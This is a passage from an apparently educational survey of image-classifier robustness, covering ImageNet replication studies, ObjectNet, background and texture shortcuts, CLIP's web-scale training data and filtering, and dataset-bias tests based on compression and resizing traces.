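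The errors also affect comparisons between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images in the test rose by 6 percentage points. Larger networks seem better at reproducing the systematic mistakes in the labels.

### Repeating the collection

By 2019 researchers had been comparing their models on the same 50,000 validation images for most of a decade. If they had in effect tuned the models to those images, the models would do worse on new ones. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, showed them to Mechanical Turk workers, and selected 10,000 new images, now called ImageNetV2. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower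 on these images than on the original validation set.

Tuning to the old images is a poor explanation, because the models kept almost the same order, and the ones with the highest scores on the old set tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues looked instead at selection frequency, the share of workers who say that an image contains the object in question. They built three versions of the new set from the same pool:

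| | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation set had a mean of 0.71. Changing how strictly the workers' votes filter the images can therefore move every model's accuracy by 14 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models generalize poorly to images only slightly harder than those they were built on.

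Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten workers judge each image, so its measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, and matching two sets on noisy estimates does not match them on the real thing. An invented example shows why. Suppose every image is either clear, with a true frequency of 0.8, or unclear, with 0.5, and that clear images make up 80 per cent of the original set but 40 per cent of the Flickr pool. Take an image that 7 out of 10 workers selected. By Bayes' rule it is clear with probability

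$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.201}{0.8 \times 0.201 + 0.2 \times 0.117} \approx 0.87 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.4 \times 0.201}{0.4 \times 0.201 + 0.6 \times 0.117} \approx 0.53$$

depending on whether it came from the original set or from Flickr. Here 0.201 and 0.117 are the chances of exactly seven votes for a clear and an unclear image. The expected true frequency is 0.76 in the original set and 0.66 in the Flickr pool, although both images measured 0.7. The new set would be harder without anyone intending it.

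After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop, so most of the gap was probably an artefact of the matching. But the models are still less accurate on harder photographs of the same objects, whatever the reason those photographs entered the test.

### ObjectNet: varying the photographs on purpose

ImageNetV2 copied ImageNet's procedure, including its bias towards objects that people chose to photograph and caption. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed this bias in *ObjectNet* (2019), a test set of 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. They paid workers to photograph objects at home. Instructions for each picture specified the object, its orientation, the room and the camera angle, so a worker might have to lay a chair on its side in a bathroom and photograph it from above. ObjectNet has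 no matching training set, so developers cannot fit a model to the same conditions.

The accuracy of models trained on ImageNet fell by 40 to 45 points on the shared categories. The instructions broke the usual links between an object and its room, pose and viewpoint, so the experiment suggests that models had depended on those links. But the pictures also differed in other ways, as the objects are often small in the frame and surrounded by other household items. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Ali Borji (2021) cropped the pictures to the target object and found that accuracy rose by 20 to 30 per cent. By his account, this recovers only 10 to 15 per cent of the reported loss, so clutter explains some of the failure, while pose, viewpoint and other differences explain most of it.

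### Backgrounds and other spurious features

ObjectNet's pictures differ from ImageNet's in too many ways to isolate the effect of the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues isolated it in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by editing ImageNet photographs. They grouped some of the categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and musical instrument, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. Networks trained on backgrounds alone scored well above the 11 per cent accuracy expected by chance.

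Xiao and colleagues' most useful comparison puts the same object on a background from another picture of its own class and then on one from a random class. Both images are composites with the same rough edges around the object, so a difference in accuracy must come from the match between object and background. Accuracy was consistently lower with the random backgrounds. When the researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object, they could make a model misclassify up to 87.5 per cent of objects that it had recognised correctly. That figure describes the worst case. Even if each pairing failed independently only one time in a thousand, trying a thousand backgrounds would produce at least one misclassification for 63 per cent of the objects. The comparison of same-class and random backgrounds is a better guide to ordinary use.

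More accurate models tended to rely less on backgrounds, even though they were also better at extracting information from backgrounds shown alone.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 categories without choosing a feature in advance, whereas Xiao and colleagues had set out to look for backgrounds. A network's score for a category is a weighted sum of the numbers from its encoder. For each category, they applied principal component analysis to these weighted numbers across the training images to find the main directions in which the numbers vary. People then looked at the images that scored highest along each direction, with a heat map of the pixels responsible. One direction for hummingbirds responded to red feeders, and one for freight cars responded to graffiti.

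A heat map can highlight a feeder even if the feeder has little effect on the prediction, so Neuhaus and colleagues also collected pictures that contain the feature but not the object. They counted a feature as harmful only if these pictures were enough to trigger the category, and feeders without birds did make networks predict "hummingbird". Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such pictures for each of 100 categories. It shows how specific natural shortcuts can be. Someone designing a set like Waterbirds would probably not think of graffiti as a shortcut, and balancing indoor and outdoor scenes would not remove it.

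### Texture against shape

A spurious feature can also be part of the object itself. A network that recognises fur can name most cats without using their outline. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built a network that relied only on such local details. It classified ImageNet photographs from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, without any information about how the patches fit together, and its five best guesses included the official label 87.6 per cent of the time.

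In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues proposed that ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, recognise objects more by texture than by shape. They tested people and CNNs, including ResNet-50, on images made with style transfer, which gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted "cat" as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision, and left out any other answer. People made shape decisions 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50.

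Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images made shape-based decisions 81 per cent of the time. The same architecture could therefore use shape when the training set required it.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reached a similar view in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), and found one cause of the bias in how developers prepare the images. During training, programs usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes less than a tenth of it, and enlarge it. A small piece of a cat is mostly fur, so it shows texture but little of the cat's shape. Networks trained on larger pieces, with added blur, noise and colour changes, preferred shape in most cases.

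Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that testing a network on images with two conflicting cues shows which cue has more influence on its answer, not how much its accuracy depends on either. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. CNNs depended mostly on local shape, such as short stretches of contour, and newer architectures depended on it less.

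*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty. It tested five strong networks on objects whose outline conflicted with their texture. The networks identified the shape in 35 per cent of trials and the texture in 27 per cent, which by the usual calculation is a texture bias of 44 per cent. But in well over a third of trials they identified neither. People told to name the shape did so 87 per cent of the time, and people told to name the texture did so 56 per cent of the time. The bias score excludes trials in which a network identifies neither, so it hides the largest difference between these networks and people.

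Some of the disagreement comes from the word "shape", which can mean local contour or the arrangement of the whole. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of tests from psychology, includes an experiment that separates the two. The experimenters cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipped one half left to right, and lined the halves up again to make a single figure. This preserves nearly all the local contour but disrupts the overall arrangement. People recognised far fewer of these figures than of intact ones, while networks did about equally well on both. Training intended to make networks use the overall arrangement failed. The networks in the Geirhos experiment may have learned to rely on contours more than fur without learning what an entire cat looks like.

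Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the architecture and argues that more data or altered images will not fix the problem. Kayyam works for BrainChip, which sells chips for neural networks. The claim concerns only CNNs. The results with repainted images count against it if shape means contour, and the flipped silhouettes support it if shape means the form as a whole. Doshi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of images from the same pieces, so that only the arrangement separates, say, a rabbit from a wolf. A network restricted to small patches did no better than chance. The best of the 86 models were transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, trained on very large collections without category labels. Doshi and colleagues suggest building systems that use both shape and texture instead of choosing between them.

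Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on everyday objects drawn as broken contours. According to an earlier account of this work, most networks barely exceeded chance, and only those trained on billions of images came near human accuracy. A larger training set clearly helped, but with about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet.

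### The silhouette study of September 2026

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in *iScience*. According to an agency report on the Swiss site cash.ch, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. They turned some pictures into black silhouettes and others into patches of texture with no outline. In others, they filled the frame with small copies of the object, which keeps the inner details but destroys the overall form.

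No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette was available. Models trained on images with text came closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* (2026) reports He's conclusion that today's models do not fully resemble people, despite training on enormous numbers of photographs that people took.

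In a follow-up, the team filled the outlines with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily, but most of the networks answered "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode", which are all ImageNet categories. Burgert and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a cat-shaped area of crosses does resemble chain mail, and a network that must pick one category has to ignore either the shape or the texture. The objection does not apply to the black silhouettes, which contain no competing texture.

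### Later models on the older tests

On several of the older tests, the gaps have shrunk considerably. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, scores 76 per cent on ImageNet, 64 on ImageNetV2 and 33 on ObjectNet. The largest version of SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025 and trained on captioned web images, scores 85, 80 and 88. Its ObjectNet score is flattering because a model usually chooses among only the 113 categories shared with ImageNet, rather than all 1,000, but ResNet-101 still scored much lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 still scores about 5 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

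Models' preference for shape has also risen. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report 87 per cent shape decisions on the cat-and-elephant test, compared with 96 per cent for people. The silhouette study suggests that the remaining gap is larger than it appears.

The best models passed 90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet by 2022, and problems with the labels now make further gains harder to interpret. For *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made under an evaluation that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct. About 40 per cent were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, and the team drew on these to build a test of 68 images that any good model should get right.

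## Web-scale image and caption sets: what size and variety add

ImageNet could grow only as fast as its makers could pay people to check the pictures. In 2021 OpenAI avoided this cost with CLIP, a method for training on photographs and the text that appears beside them on the web. Its training set had about 400 million image-caption pairs, roughly 300 times the number of images in ImageNet's standard subset. Such sets are both larger and more varied than ImageNet, so researchers needed separate experiments to find out whether size or variety improves the models.

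### Learning from captions

CLIP trains two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Both produce lists of numbers of the same length, so a program can compute a similarity s between any image and any caption. Each training step takes a batch of B pairs and compares every image with every caption. The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image:

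$$L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The loss is again cross-entropy, with the other captions in the batch as the wrong labels. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the one most similar to the photograph. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task.

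Captions also change which features are core. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced many ImageNet photographs back to their original text on Flickr. One photograph labeled "drake" in ImageNet has the original title "Reflected Duck" and the tags "lake", "water" and "bird". The water is therefore a core feature for a model that has to match this text to the picture.

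### From web crawl to training set

OpenAI searched for image-caption pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The cap stops common subjects from filling the set. OpenAI never released the dataset, so most other researchers use public collections such as LAION-400M and LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs.

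Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, describe each step in building a similar collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

1. They extracted image addresses and the descriptions that page authors had attached to the images. After they removed repeated pairs, about 88 billion remained.
2. They tried to download 40 billion of these and got 16.8 billion.
3. Automatic checks for obscene or threatening text and explicit pictures removed about 19 per cent, leaving 13.6 billion.
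4. They removed near-copies of images in their test sets, which would have inflated the scores, and blurred faces. A random selection from the remaining 13.1 billion gave a pool of 12.8 billion pairs.

Much of this text has little to do with the picture, so most teams filter further. Simple rules keep only English captions of more than two words, or only images above a minimum size. A stronger filter uses a CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image. LAION-2B, for example, kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

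DataComp distributes its pool as a list of web addresses, and some images disappear over time. The smallest version lists 12.8 million pairs, of which *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) recovered 11.49 million and *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) only 8.77 million. Comparisons between filters tested on such different subsets are unreliable.

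### What filtering gains

DataComp fixes the network, the training code and the number of examples processed, so only the choice of pairs can change the result. At the largest scale, training processes 12.8 billion examples, so a subset of 1.4 billion pairs passes through the network about nine times. Gadre and colleagues then test the model on 38 tasks without further training.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
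|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Best 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Best 30%, and similar to ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Discarding nearly nine tenths of the pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter removes. But part of the gain comes from tailoring the data to the test, because the last filter keeps only pictures that resemble ImageNet's training images. The average score across all tasks rose by 4.2 points, and this filter did slightly worse than LAION-2B's rule at matching images to captions.

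A strict filter also needs a large starting pool. At DataComp's smallest scale, the same filter left 1.4 million pairs, and the model trained on them averaged 14.4 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent when filtering by CLIP score alone.

### Learning curves

To estimate how many examples are enough, developers train on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve to the errors. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, use the usual form, a power law with a floor:

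$$f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon$$

Here x is the number of examples, c sets how fast the error falls as x grows, and ε is the error that remains no matter how many examples one adds. Suppose a team trains the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 photographs and measures errors of 50, 30 and 22 per cent.

1. The first tenfold increase removed 20 points and the second removed 8. On this curve each drop is the same multiple of the one before, here 0.4. That multiple equals 10⁻ᶜ, so c is about 0.40.
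2. The next tenfold increase should remove 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points, so a million photographs should give an error of 18.8 per cent.
3. All the later drops together add up to 5.3 points, which puts the floor at 16.7 per cent. If the team needs an error of 10 per cent, more photographs of this kind will never be enough.

The floor is the least reliable part of the forecast. If the third error had been 23 per cent instead of 22, the same calculation would put the floor at 19.2. Subsets can also be too small to show the curve. With DataComp's unfiltered pools of 12.8 million, 128 million and 1.28 billion pairs, ImageNet error was 97.5, 82.4 and 54.1 per cent. The second drop is nearly twice the first, which a curve of this form cannot produce. The model trained on the smallest pool had barely learned anything, and the largest run also used a more powerful network.

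Repeating examples reduces error less than adding new ones. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted one curve to the error of a network trained on one billion pairs, repeated up to a hundred times, and another to the error of the same network trained on 100 billion different pairs. The first curve levels off at an ImageNet error of 26.7 per cent and the second at 23.3 per cent. A curve fitted to new examples would therefore predict too low an error for a team that can only repeat the ones it has.

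Like a held-out test, a learning curve also applies only to the kind of data that produced it.

### Separating variety from size

On ImageNetV2, OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points, half as much as models trained on ImageNet. To compare models of different overall accuracy, researchers use effective robustness. They fit a line β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new test from its ImageNet accuracy, using ordinary ImageNet models, and measure how far above the line another model f lies:

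$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models that score 75 per cent on ImageNet score 63 per cent on ImageNetV2, a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score that reaches 69 per cent on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues looked for the source of this advantage. Earlier studies had ruled out size by training on random subsets, which lowered accuracy on both tests and moved the models along the same line. To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with their ordinary labels. The text gave no extra robustness. They then took a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, pretrained on the images alone, and used the captions only to look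 for category names. This simple method matched CLIP training. They concluded that the robustness comes from more varied images, and that captions help only by making such images easier to collect.

The evidence that language is not the cause of CLIP's robustness is good but comes from weak models. The best network trained on the ImageNet captions reached only 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this low range of accuracy and treats the cause as unsettled. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the web training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. The models kept most of their advantage, which suggests that similarity to the test images is not the main explanation.

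Fang and colleagues compared whole collections, which differ in many ways besides variety. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the mixture directly, adding styles such as paintings and clip art to captioned photographs. Adding more styles improved recognition in a style the model had not been trained on. But when training included sketches of some categories, the model did worse on sketches of the other categories than when training included no sketches. The model probably learned pencil lines as a spurious feature of the categories that came with sketches. Variety therefore helps less when each style covers only some of the categories.

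### How often a concept appears

A set with billions of pictures can still have very few of a particular kind of snake. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appeared in the training sets of CLIP and image-generating models. They searched the captions for each concept, searched the pictures with an image-tagging model, and counted the image-caption pairs in which both searches found it.

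Accuracy on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pictures showing it. If ten times as many pictures adds ten points, going from 100 pictures to 1,000 takes 900 new ones, while the same gain starting from 100,000 takes 900,000. The trend held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and also for models trained on entirely synthetic image-caption pairs.

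These comparisons are between different concepts, so frequency may not be the only cause. Rare concepts are often hard to tell from similar ones. A wormsnake resembles other small brown snakes, so a thousand extra pictures might help less than the line predicts. A clean test would vary only the number of wormsnake pictures in one training set.

More crawling fills the gaps slowly, because different web collections lack the same concepts. Over two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the sets, and the counts were strongly correlated across sets (0.63 to 0.97), even though the sets were collected and filtered differently. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

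### One hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested how much size alone helps. They collected 100 billion image-caption pairs with almost no filtering and drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so those using the one-billion set went through it 100 times and those using the ten-billion set went through it ten times. The errors below are for their largest network. The last column estimates, from a fitted curve, the error that network would approach if it trained on the ten-billion set forever.

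| Task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Floor for 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
| Household objects worldwide (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 44.2% |
| Landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| Where a Dollar Street photograph was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% | 56.4% |

Increasing the training set from ten to a hundred billion pairs made no significant difference on the established benchmarks, but it did on the tests of cultural diversity. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that this scale is vital for inclusive systems. Their figures support a narrower claim, because the large gains are in guessing where a picture was taken, a task for which the surroundings are a core feature. Recognition of the household objects themselves improved by only 1.2 points, not much more than the 0.7 on ImageNet. The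 floors of the fitted curves also suggest that longer training on ten billion pairs could match the 100-billion result on objects, but not on places.

Choosing the data differently also helped rare subjects, and took fewer resources. Seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, together made up 0.8 per cent of the pairs. Raising each to 1 per cent clearly improved results in those languages and did little harm to results in the others. Filtering by CLIP score improved results on the Western benchmarks but lowered them on the culturally diverse tests. A filter that raises ImageNet accuracy may therefore be discarding the rare subjects that a large crawl was supposed to supply.

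### Backgrounds in CLIP models

CLIP models depend on backgrounds too. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds images, which it had not been trained on. CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 per cent on land. The accuracy on land is better than the 60 per cent worst-group accuracy of the network that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds, but the gap between the two backgrounds is still large for the same birds.

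Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same effect in natural photographs. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they found the background where one CLIP model did best ("easy") and the one where it did worst ("hard"), and kept only animals with a gap of more than 5 points. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals in 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass.

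Over all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1 to 37.0 per cent. A gap was inevitable because the photographs were chosen using this model, so the results for other CLIP models are more informative. The table gives some of these for a smaller network (ViT-B/16) and a larger one (ViT-L/14). The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error on hard photographs divided by the error on easy ones.

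| Network and training set | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| Smaller, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| Smaller, DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| Larger, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Larger, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Larger, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

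Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind barely helps, while larger networks and cleaner data make models more robust. The first conclusion holds up well, since training on five times as many LAION pairs reduced the drop by less than two points. The second is doubtful. Larger networks and cleaner data reduced errors on both kinds of photograph, but the models still made nearly twice as many errors on the hard ones as on the easy ones. These models are more accurate overall, and the ratio doesn't show that they depend less on the background.

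They also report that ImageNet-trained models lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models do. This is weak evidence about which kind of model is more robust, because they chose the photographs to expose a CLIP model's failures, much as earlier tests targeted the failures of ImageNet models.

A more basic objection is that the hard photographs may differ in more than background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid parts of each image from a CLIP model to find which parts its answer depended on. They attributed only 6.2 per cent of errors in the easy group and 7.3 per cent in the hard group to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and some hard groups also showed the animal in a different pose.

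These objections weaken CounterAnimal as a measurement, but they do not show that backgrounds have no effect. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, masked out everything except the main object before classifying it, and accuracy rose on CounterAnimal and on four other tests of spurious features. Agarwal and colleagues' method may also miss some of the effect, because grassland could tip a close decision towards "cheetah" even if the model relies mostly on the animal. When they used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 different backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, and by more than 50 for some categories. In the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object. However, the average overstates the drop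 in ordinary use, because pairings such as a swan in a living room are more unusual than a polar bear on grass.

*From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP models with linear classifiers on known spurious features, including those that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet. CLIP models were more robust to these features, but captions introduced other shortcuts, and the models were much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside the picture.

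### Near misses and model-written captions

A random batch rarely requires CLIP to distinguish fine details. Suppose an image of a duck on a lake has a similarity of 8 to its own caption, 7 to "a goose on a lake" and 1 to "a filing cabinet". The loss turns these into probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007. Training pushes each wrong caption away in proportion to its probability, so the goose caption contributes about 400 times as much as the cabinet caption. Detecting water is enough to rule out the cabinet, but the model has to use the bird to rule out the goose.

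Researchers call such near misses hard negatives. In an object detection set, the equivalent is a photograph of an empty lake labeled "duck: absent". Such photographs supply the exceptions that Waterbirds has too few of, provided someone has checked them for ducks that are hard to see.

*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) uses a related idea to select training pairs. It first keeps the 70 per cent of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Then it swaps a phrase in each caption ("goose" might become "duck") and measures how much the score changes. If the score barely changes, a model can learn little about that phrase from the pair, however well the whole caption fits the image. Selection continues until half of the original set is left.

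*TuringViT* (2026) replaces all web text with captions written by a model. It takes images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, removes poor ones by rule, and captions the rest. It then scores each caption against other images as well as its own. "A bird near water" may be correct, but it gets a low score because it fits thousands of pictures. This also avoids a fault in ordinary CLIP training, which treats every other caption in the batch as wrong even when it is true of the image.

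Models are also beginning to design the filters. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* gives a coding agent DataComp's metadata and lets it write a filter, train a model on the filtered data and revise the filter after seeing the test scores. One cycle takes about four hours on a single processor. Because the agent revises its filters using the same 38 tasks on which it is judged, an external test is needed to tell whether the filters improve the data or merely fit the benchmark.

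## Camera and compression traces: shortcuts people cannot see

Training a model to identify which collection a photograph came from can show whether the collections differ. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, did this with 12 collections used for object recognition, including ImageNet. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each, and it identified the right collection for 39 per cent of new images, against 8 per cent by chance. When they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. Some of the reasons were easy to see, such as the many side views in one collection and the many racing cars in ImageNet.

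Collections also differ in ways people don't notice. A camera's lens and sensor, a website's resizing program and file compression all leave small, regular patterns in the pixels. A network can detect these patterns and may use them as shortcuts.

### Telling web collections apart

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with three much larger collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp. They trained a network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of 84.7 per cent of new images, where chance is 33 per cent. As a control, they drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small samples but did no better than chance on new images, so the 84.7 per cent accuracy must come from real differences between the collections.

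People found the task much harder. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent. To test whether the networks relied on compression or colour traces, Liu and He disrupted those traces by damaging all the training and test images. Accuracy was still 78.1 per cent with heavy blur and 75.1 per cent with heavy noise, so they concluded that the networks were using more than low-level traces.

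Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They find it suspicious that a tiny network easily beats people at a task that supposedly requires understanding the pictures, and they think the main clue is image size. DataComp has by far the most images around 100 pixels across, while CC has the most around 640. Networks usually need inputs of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so a program enlarges the small images and shrinks the large ones. Each operation leaves its own traces, from which a network can estimate the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested this in three ways:

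- They gave three trained networks artificial textures that showed no objects. The networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, and 49 to 57 per cent of the 640-pixel textures to CC.
- They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, to disrupt the resizing traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87 per cent to 68–72 per cent.
- They shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, so that only the detail lost in resizing remained. Networks trained on these residual images reached 88 to 89 per cent.

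The textures show that networks respond to image size when they have no other cue. The other two tests are harder to interpret, because resizing also affects the objects. Shrinking an image removes real detail. Liu and He had shrunk theirs even further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and lost only 6 points when training on 100 times as many images. A residual image also contains the edges that resizing blurred, so it probably still shows the outlines of objects.

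### Clustering by content

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measure, which is meant to respond only to what the pictures show:

1. DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images without labels, computes a representation of each image.
2. A program reduces each representation to 20 numbers, while trying to keep similar images close together.
3. A clustering algorithm (k-means) sorts the images into three clusters without knowing which collection they came from.
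4. The clusters are matched to the three collections in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

If the collections differed greatly in content, the clusters should roughly match them. The accuracy was only 47 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when the same encoder was fine-tuned to name the collection. The method does find real categories, since it reached 82 per cent on a standard set with ten kinds of object. It also ignored a difference in resolution. When Saleknia and Sabokrou mixed DataComp images with sharpened, enlarged copies of them, the clusters separated the two no better than chance, although a linear classifier using the same encoder was right 77 per cent of the time. They conclude that the usual test greatly overstates differences in content.

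However, clustering finds only the largest divisions among the images. Suppose one collection contains photographs of people and animals, and another contains drawings of people and animals. If the encoder separates people from animals more strongly than photographs from drawings, two clusters will split the images by subject. Each cluster will then contain images from both collections, and the accuracy will be 50 per cent even though the collections have no style in common.

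There is also direct evidence that the content differs. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had a model describe each picture in one sentence and trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. It identified the right collection 63.8 per cent of the time. The descriptions carry no resizing traces, so the subjects of the pictures must contain much more information about the collection than the clustering result suggests. A classifier trained on maps showing only the kind of object at each point was right 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent for the original images.

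Both explanations are therefore partly right, and the accuracy of a dataset classifier cannot separate them. It shows that the datasets differ in some way that a network can detect. It does not show whether a network trained to recognise objects would also use invisible traces.

### Traces in trained encoders

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 encoders that other teams had trained. They began with JPEG compression, which shrinks files by rounding off fine detail. A quality setting controls how coarsely it rounds, and another setting (chroma subsampling) controls whether it stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. They saved ImageNet pictures with six combinations of these settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the combination from an encoder's output. With the best encoders,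 the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

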